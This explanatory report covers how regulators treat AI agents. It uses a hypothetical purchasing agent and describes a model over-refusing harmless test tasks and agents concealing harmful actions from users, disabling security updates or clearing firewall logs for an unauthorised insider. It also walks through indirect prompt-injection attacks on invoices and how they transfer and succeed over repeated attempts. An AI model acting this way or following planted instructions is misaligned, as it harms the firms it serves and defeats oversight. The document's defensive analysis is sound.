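# How regulators govern AI agents: tool use, delegated action and prompt injection

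## How an AI agent acts and whom the rules address

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other programs. It can search a mailbox, query a database, file a form or make a payment. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually chooses the steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds and handle expense claims, and consumers are starting to get them for shopping, booking and household bills.

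Much of the law that applies to AI agents never mentions them. The EU AI Act, for example, does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the preliminary view that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover them. Four UK regulators took a similar position in March 2026. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper on where the technology may go, they agreed that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". The four are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom, which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Because regulators are mostly applying existing categories to agents, they have to know what an agent does and who is responsible for it.

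### The working cycle

A person sets a goal, such as "deal with today's invoices". The agent's software, which engineers call scaffolding, sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the goal, and a list of the available tools and how to request each one. The model works out a plan and returns a tool call, which is a request that names an outside function and fills in its details, such as a search of the mailbox for unread messages from suppliers. Ordinary code carries out the search. The scaffolding appends the results to the text and sends it all back to the model, which returns the next request. This repeats until the model returns a closing message instead of a tool call.

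*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request, and either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. Conventional software therefore always holds the request before the operation runs and could refuse it, so a spending limit or a requirement for human approval can be applied at that point.

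*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, explains that the model's input grows with the conversation and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, potentially reaching the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. An email that the agent read at step two is therefore still in the model's input at step seven, unless the software has trimmed it.

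With a chatbot, a person can check the output before acting on it. If asked how to answer a supplier, the chatbot drafts a reply, and someone reads it, corrects it and decides whether to send it. This is still true when the chatbot can look things up. As the DRCF points out, many assistants can search the web, but an agent uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting, often by calling further tools.

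### A purchasing agent

A small, hypothetical British maker of garden furniture subscribes to a purchasing agent from a software company, which built the agent on a large AI laboratory's model. The agent reads supplier emails, checks invoices and pays them. It may pay up to £2,000 without approval, but must wait for the office manager to approve anything above that.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the parts of an agentic AI system. The furniture firm's agent has all of them. Besides the model, it has tools, which are the functions that reach the mailbox, the accounts program and the bank. Its outside data are the emails and their attachments. Its memory might include a note that one timber merchant always bills in two instalments. Its permissions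 are the log-ins and the payment mandate that the firm has given it.

An ordinary invoice, £640 for cardboard packaging, might take nine tool calls:

1. Search the purchasing mailbox for unread messages.
2. Open the attached invoice and extract its text.
3. Fetch the matching purchase order from the accounts program.
4. Fetch the delivery record, to confirm that the packaging arrived.
5. Fetch the supplier's file, to compare the bank details with those on the invoice.
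6. Search the ledger for an earlier payment of the same invoice.
7. Instruct the bank to pay £640.
8. Record the payment in the ledger.
9. Email the supplier to confirm.

The first six calls only fetch information. The agent then moves money, changes the books and writes to an outsider in the firm's name. If nothing looks odd, nobody at the firm knows about any of it until they next open the ledger.

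Most of the policy questions arise because the agent acts before anyone reads its output, reads text from strangers, and uses somebody else's rights.

A chatbot's user can check its answer before acting on it, but an agent that acts on its own removes that check. It also combines separate decisions, which the DRCF calls "bundling". The DRCF's example is a shopping agent that collects personal data, compares products, accepts terms, pays and shares data with third parties without presenting each step to the user as a separate choice. The regulators are worried partly about consent, because it may be unclear what a consumer has asked the agent to do and when the agent will come back to them.

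Anyone who knows the purchasing address, even a stranger, can add text to the model's input alongside the firm's own instructions. This allows prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

The rights matter because the bank receives call seven under the firm's credentials, so the payment looks like one the firm authorised even if someone has misled the agent.

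A purchasing agent pays without anyone checking, as a standing order does; reads strangers' mail, as a spam filter does; and spends an employer's money, as a bookkeeper does. None of these is new by itself, but the agent does all three at once, and what it reads in the mail can affect what it pays.

### Levels of autonomy

The DRCF paper sorts AI services into five levels by how much they do before a person steps in. It gives concrete tasks for the lower three levels and describes the upper two only in general terms. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to the furniture firm.

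| Level | The DRCF's description | At the furniture firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document or extracting a table | Turns a supplier's invoice into a row of figures |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search or calendars, and leaves execution to the user | Checks the invoice against the order and suggests paying it |
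| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from end to end once the user authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim or closing help-desk tickets | Pays invoices of up to £2,000 and reports back |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions | Spots a rise in packaging costs, collects quotes and asks before changing supplier |
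| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and a kill switch | Runs the whole purchasing budget and rewrites its own checks |

The purchasing agent is an operator. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level, such as customer-support software that sorts tickets before a human takes over and agents that automate expense claims. They called the top two levels largely theoretical, but they also cited a fairly ambitious system that the insurer Allianz had already launched, in which seven specialised agents work together on a single claim for spoiled food.

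That picture dates from March and leaves out what happened later in the year. On 30 October the same regulators announced, in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), that they were preparing for the growing availability of personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to ministers setting out what its members expect of firms that bring these agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, names Meta's Muse as an example and quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

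The law firm Ashurst, in its *DRCF* commentary, supports classifying agents by level because a tool that summarises a document raises very different questions from an operator that triggers payments and shares personal data. It expects this classification to become a first step in firms' risk assessments. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how several legal systems treat agents, disputes the AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy". It argues that an agent's autonomy does not come in levels or on a sliding scale, because the agent combines its loop and its tools into new routes that nobody programmed.

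If someone disconnects the payment function, the furniture firm's agent becomes an assistant, even though the model and loop stay the same. The levels are best read as describing what a deployer has allowed, which is useful to know but can be changed in an afternoon. They carry no legal duties, and the DRCF states at the front of its paper that readers should not take it as a sign of current or future policy.

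### The parties and their legal names

The £640 payment involves several parties. The AI laboratory is the model developer. The software company, which connected the model to the mailbox, accounts and bank, is the agent developer. The furniture firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority. The office manager, who sets the agent's goals and answers its questions, is the user. Affected third parties are people who never chose the agent, such as a supplier whose invoice it wrongly rejects or a customer whose address appears in a forwarded email.

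The AI Act defines its own terms in *Article 3*. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks), or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. So the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the furniture firm, if the Act applies to it, is a deployer. The office manager has no separate role, and Article 3 does not define an affected person. The Act also uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and others, a meaning unrelated to the DRCF's third level.

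Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). Article 3 limits that label to systems that can serve a variety of purposes, so an agent that only handles invoices may well fall outside it, though it would still be an AI system.

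Roles also shift with small changes in the facts. Suppose the firm drops its subscription and has a contractor build a purchasing agent on a freely available model. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, classifies a business as a provider in a nearly identical case, where it builds an internal tool on Meta's Llama model and offers it to its own team under the company name. The firm would also be a deployer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reaches that reading for providers that use their own systems, since the Act in effect equates deploying with using. A firm with several AI systems has to work out its role separately for each, as Steptoe's *Who will the EU AI Act apply to?* notes.

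The Act covers deployers established or located in the EU, while providers can be based elsewhere. A furniture maker with premises only in Britain falls outside the rule for deployers, but would fall within it if it opened a Dublin branch that ran the same agent. Steptoe adds that the Act may also reach organisations outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it, so a British firm with Irish suppliers might still be covered.

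Article 3 of the Act does not count someone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. A consumer whose personal AI agent books a holiday therefore has no deployer's duties, and no one else takes on those duties on the consumer's behalf, so the rules mainly address the provider.

Dividing duties among several companies makes it unclear who is accountable, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know more about how and where the agent works, so each depends on information that another holds. The Act separates model providers from system providers and has a further term, "downstream provider", for a company that builds a model into its own system, so *Mind The Gap* overstates the problem when it faults the Act for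 assigning liability to two rigid roles. Its complaint still holds in part, because the definitions do not settle how to divide the blame when the model's error, the software company's design and the firm's permissive settings together cause a wrong payment.

The UK CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if someone else designed the agent. This helps the furniture firm's customers, but it does not settle what the firm and the software company owe each other, or what either owes a supplier.

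### Law, guidance and voluntary frameworks

The documents that govern agents differ in legal force. Binding law creates duties that authorities or courts can enforce. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July, is binding. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity, online services and product liability among the other EU laws that agent providers must follow at the same time. A regulator's interpretation of existing law adds no new duties but shows how an enforcer is likely to apply existing ones. The CMA's guidance, for example, is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but a business that breaks the underlying consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Germany's federal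 network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not binding either. Voluntary frameworks recommend good practice, and ignoring them is not in itself an offence. One example is the six cyber agencies' guidance, which advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm that lets software spend £2,000 at a time is arguably already not following that advice.

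## Prompt injection and why it cannot simply be patched

The furniture maker's purchasing agent reads whatever arrives in its mailbox. Suppose an attacker breaks into the email account of the firm's timber merchant and sends the firm a £1,480 invoice for a real delivery. The invoice looks normal on screen, but it also contains text that the attacker wrote for the agent and that a person would not notice.

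The agent opens the attachment and extracts the text, which puts the attacker's words into the model's input alongside the firm's standing instructions. The purchase order and delivery record both match the invoice, but the bank details differ from those on file for the supplier. Normally the agent would stop and ask the office manager, but the model follows the hidden text, accepts the new account and requests a payment to it. The amount is under £2,000, so the agent needs no approval. The bank receives a valid instruction under the firm's credentials and pays. The agent then marks the invoice as paid, and the firm may not find out until the supplier asks for its money.

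This is an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrived in material that the agent read. In a direct injection, the user types them in. The attacker did not need access to the furniture firm's systems. Commercial products have had the same weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that showed how an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything.

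Victims often have little chance of noticing an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that users tend to see only an agent's final message, which may leave out the harmful action. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit it from an otherwise normal summary.

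### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. An attacker can use this to read or change an entire database. SQL injection has a structural fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets the text as part of the command.

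In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. The post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, is advice with no legal force. David C argues that a database engine processes commands differently from data, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary because it receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The firm's instructions, the office manager's goal and the merchant's invoice are part of that sequence.

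Developers can label the invoice as data and train the model to ignore orders inside it. But the model's response to the label is still a prediction, which a cleverly written invoice can change. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

The post suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. This is an old computer security term for a trusted program with wide rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

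SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because few websites had defenses against them. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies build language models into most of their software.

The argument applies to the model and leaves open whether the software around it can enforce a boundary. The code that handles each tool call can still refuse a payment, even if the model has been completely misled by the invoice. David C therefore recommends putting safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

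### How often attacks succeed

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports early measurements of agent hijacking. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich in which an agent comes across planted instructions while working on a legitimate task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

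The strongest attack already in circulation succeeded against the model 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, then wrote new attacks for the same model, developing them on some of the simulated office tasks and testing them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other settings they weren't designed for, including a simulated bank. The model is long out of date, but the jump in success rate is still a good reason to distrust any score based on old attacks alone.

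A much larger test followed in a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK institute and several AI laboratories. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered office tools, programming and the control of a computer screen. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

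A buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is a safer one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and its training matter more than capability.

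They describe their rates as an upper bound. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and a stranger writing to the furniture firm would have neither advantage. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models.

However, these rates understate the risk of financial loss. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user, but a firm loses money to a thief even if the agent reports the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, whether or not it concealed it, in about 16% of attempts, twice its headline rate. Robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%.

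Developers have since reported better results. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026) cites the June safety report's success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes the successor, Mythos 5.1, as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

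Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, gives a less favourable account in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and it criticises Anthropic for reporting such setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts could be right. Anthropic's own summary places Mythos 5 between two predecessors on coding and computer-use tests, so the verdict may depend on which predecessor it is compared with.

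Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to figures OpenAI published in October. The indirect score applies to the furniture firm, because its attackers write to the mailbox. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and the company reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor is an AI security company with a commercial interest in alarming results, but this result agrees with the competition's.

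These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking models, because the tests differed in their tasks, the attackers' skill and the number of attempts allowed. Developers do not always disclose the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published how attack success rates change between one attempt and 200.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

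Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker can email a hundred invoices for almost nothing, and if p is 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
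|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% (lowest in the competition) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (highest in the competition) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only hostile messages count as attempts, so a firm that receives a thousand honest invoices and one hostile one has faced one attempt.

The result of this calculation also depends heavily on what the published rate measures. Digital Applied reports a rate of 0.41% for Anthropic's model, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate for a single attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, it already accounts for the repeated attempts, and the risk is more than a hundred times smaller.

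Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. CAISI took five malicious tasks with an average success rate of 57% and tried each attack 25 times. With p at 57%, the formula predicts near-certain success after a handful of tries, but the average rose only to 80%. The tasks differed widely. Some attacks worked most of the time and gained little from repetition, while others sometimes failed all 25 times. A formula that assumes the same success rate for every task will overstate the attacker's chances.

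An attacker who succeeds once, however, can reuse the same attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who starts with a 0.5% chance of success may therefore have closer to a 50% chance after the first success. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, and one family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

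This result may worry regulators more. The company that built the furniture maker's agent presumably sells it to many other firms, and an invoice that works against one copy will probably work against others. Many firms could then suffer losses at the same time, and an average rate per attempt does not show that risk.

David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine a prompt injection attack, so a firm that logs and investigates failed tool calls may catch an attack early enough to stop it.

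### Defences that lower the success rate

Most defences aim to reduce p. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the user and the developer over anything in a document. They can use a separate model to filter suspicious instructions out of incoming text. They can also mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the genuine task after it.

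Training helps, but it does not make a model immune. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of successful attacks from the competition, and 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Yet the 13 models that attackers compromised in the competition included Meta's SecAlign-70B, which came out of research on training models to resist prompt injection. Simple blocklists do worse, since an attacker can rephrase the same order in endless ways. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

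These measures are still worth using. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the chance of a breach in 100 independent attempts from 63% to under 10%. But at the lower rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Cautious models can also refuse legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one of their benchmarks. They suspect the model associated the test environment, which researchers had built for prompt injection, with an attack. If so, it may refuse fewer harmless tasks in a real office.

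### Defences that limit the harm

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will mislead the model and to restrict what can follow. David C quotes an "attractively simple" rule from a discussion between two programmers, that when a model processes text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's rights. A stranger cannot make payments from the furniture firm's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email could not either. This would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from paying any invoice it had read, and the firm bought the agent to pay invoices.

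CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models to keep the agent useful. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Before any outside text arrives, it writes a short program that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the firm's rules before each tool call.

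For the furniture firm, the program might read the amount and order number from the invoice, look up the order, check the amount against it, take the merchant's account number from the supplier's file and pay. The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot pay anyone, and nothing in the invoice can add a step to the program.

Preventing changes to the program's steps is not enough. If the program took the account number from the invoice, an attacker could put in a false one without changing any step. The rules deal with this case, for example by allowing payments only to account numbers from the supplier's file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL blocks in this way.

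CaMeL is the closest equivalent so far to a parameterised query for agents, because the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives. It does not ensure that the text is true, so a misleading invoice can still produce a wrong amount or influence which planned branch the program takes, such as paying the invoice or holding it for review.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL by running 949 attacks against each of five models in a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even though the researchers had switched off the additional rules about where values may go. On 112 separate professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged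 model has to plan how to handle information it has not seen.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far one trusts the attack figures. Two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. On these figures, a firm that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would lose a good deal of usefulness and gain no measurable security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against this reading because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might well succeed where the benchmark's attacks failed. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports their warning. The case for CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

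CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants and told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. CaMeL protected all three agents, and the first two treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and also emailed the details to the outside address.

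All the attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL in the main test worked this way. An extended version, which passes instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. The furniture maker's supplier would face the same problem if it split its product into an invoice agent and a payment agent.

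### Duties that developers and deployers can meet

Nobody currently knows how to prevent every prompt injection in a general language model, so a law that required developers to do so would be unworkable for now. None of the 13 laboratory models in the competition would have met that requirement. A fixed maximum success rate for attacks would be more realistic, but it would be easy to game and would soon be out of date, because the rate for the same model can be 11% or 81% depending on who writes the attacks.

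Developers can meet a duty to test and disclose by having skilled people attack each new model with methods adapted to it, repeating the tests as attacks improve, and publishing the results. To be useful to a deployer, the results would have to show the number of attempts, whether filters were on, and whether the attack success rate counts single attempts or whole scenarios. They should also include harmful actions that the agent did not conceal.

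Some duties to limit the consequences of prompt injection can be strict, because ordinary code can fulfil them. Although an invoice might still mislead the model, the furniture firm's supplier can promise that the software will send money only to accounts in the supplier's file and that the agent cannot edit that file. An inspector can check both without knowing how the model works. Code can also enforce limits on payment amounts and access rights, and an inspector can check those in the same way.

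The deployer decides where to use the agent and how much to entrust to it, so it can reasonably be required to consider the worst outcome. David C describes that outcome as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the furniture firm would not let a stranger make payments of up to £2,000 from its account, it should not rely on the model alone to prevent them.

A developer or deployer may owe compensation when an attack succeeds, even if it did everything that the technology allows to prevent it. The law can hold a business responsible for losses that it could not have prevented, and the CMA already tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee.

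## Limits on an agent's access, tools and tasks

A prompt injection can do harm only through the tools and log-ins that an agent already has. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of publicly available agent tools, points out that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for doing so, such as one that sends email or cryptocurrency. If the furniture maker's agent had been unable to pay unknown accounts, the hidden text in the timber merchant's invoice could not have made it send money to the thief.

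On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. Much of the guidance concerns limits on agents' access, tools and tasks. It is voluntary and is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies sort their advice by whether the reader develops, sells or operates agents. "Operator" here means a deployer, not the DRCF's third level of autonomy.

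The agencies write fairly little about prompt injection. They say that agents inherit the weakness from language models, and give the example of a phishing email that convinces an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They recommend filters and checks on whatever the agent reads, and expect such controls to "partially mitigate" many common risks. Unlike David C, they do not predict whether anyone will ever solve the problem.

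### The confused deputy

The guidance has five categories of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Its example of a privilege risk closely resembles the furniture firm's case. An organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted agent's identity.

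The agencies call this a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story behind the term, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and tell it where to write debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler the right to write files in a system directory, so that it could record statistics on its own use. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own access to overwrite it.

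Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for dangerous file names would not have helped much, because someone would have had to update the check for each new sensitive file, and it would have blocked some legitimate requests. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

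The purchasing agent has the same weakness. The invoice names a bank account, much as the customer named a file, and the agent pays into that account with the firm's authority. A payment tool built on Hardy's principle would accept only a reference that the accounts program issues for an approved supplier and that carries the right to pay that supplier. An attacker can write any account number into an invoice, but the tool would not accept it, and the attacker cannot make the accounts program issue a reference.

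The procurement scenario mixes two problems, misleading requests and stolen rights. Hardy's fix works against misleading requests. An attacker who takes over a tool and inherits the agent's rights doesn't need to mislead anyone, and the remedy for that is to give the agent narrower and shorter-lived rights.

### Risks from set-up, behaviour and interaction

Careless configuration can undo sensible permissions. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored approvals and can call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach the agents that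 handle billing and refunds.

The behaviour category covers agents that do something harmful within their permissions. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches, with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. This is a clearer case of a confused deputy than the procurement scenario, so the categories overlap. Agents can also behave badly without an attacker, as when an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

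Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools. A small flaw can make a group of agents pass the same vague task back and forth until it strains the system, and the agents may then accept one another's invented results as true. Outside tools add to the risk because attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a real one, and agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. When several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, it is also hard to establish which of them caused the error, a problem the agencies classify under accountability.

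For a fuller list of risks, the agencies refer deployers to OWASP, an open community that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. In December 2025, OWASP released its first *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). The list is also voluntary. *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the project's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), covers the ten risks: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents.

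OWASP's older list covers all applications that use language models. "Excessive agency", which roughly means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, ranked sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the edition that OWASP (2026) announced in September. The compilers tested the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, said that the experts' views matched the incident record most clearly on excessive agency.

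### Restrictions that developers and vendors build

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address their design advice mainly to developers, and their development advice to developers and vendors. The same software company is both the developer and the vendor of the purchasing agent.

Developers should separate agents by function. The furniture firm's single agent could be split into a reader that extracts figures from emails but has no access to the bank, an actuator that makes payments but never receives emails, and an orchestrator that passes work between them. This separation helps only if the software controls what passes from one agent to the next. In the demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a planted instruction reached the messaging agent inside another agent's request, so the agencies are right to ask for strict boundaries on these handoffs too.

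Developers and vendors should also restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. The list should specify versions because a tool that was safe when approved may later receive an update that nobody has examined. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, stresses that such a list is enforced from outside the agent, so it holds even when the agent misbehaves.

A list of permitted tools restricts an agent less if it includes a very general tool. An agent with a web browser can reach any site it has log-ins for, possibly including a bank's. Stein found that general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, were driving the growth in tools that act on the world.

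When one agent passes rights to another, the guidance calls for an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The orchestrator might give the actuator permission to pay £640 for one packaging order, expiring after an hour. Sotiropoulos describes how an attacker could exploit rights that lack such limits. A coding assistant's powerful access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. The attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private project or make it public. The attack would have failed if the token had expired, and a token limited to the original task would have allowed less damage.

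Agents must also not change their own privileges. The rule has to cover indirect changes, such as edits to the furniture firm's supplier file, even though people wouldn't normally think of that file as a permission setting.

### Restrictions that vendors and deployers enforce

The advice on deploying and operating agents is mainly for vendors and operators, so it applies to the furniture firm too. The firm should apply least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. An appendix of prerequisites specifies that organisations should limit rights to particular resources, operations and periods of time. Access to the accounts program is therefore too broad, and the right to read purchase orders and add payment entries for the length of a job is closer to what the agencies have in mind.

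Permissions also need checking at each call. Suppose the software checks at nine whether the agent may make payments, and stores the answer. If the office manager withdraws the right at ten, the agent will keep paying on the stored approval until someone restarts it. The agencies want a central program to check every request against the current rules and verify which agent sent it. They recommend cryptographic identities for that verification.

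Such a check blocks only what its rules prohibit. Applying the £2,000 limit at every call would not have stopped the timber merchant fraud, because the limit does not depend on who is paid.

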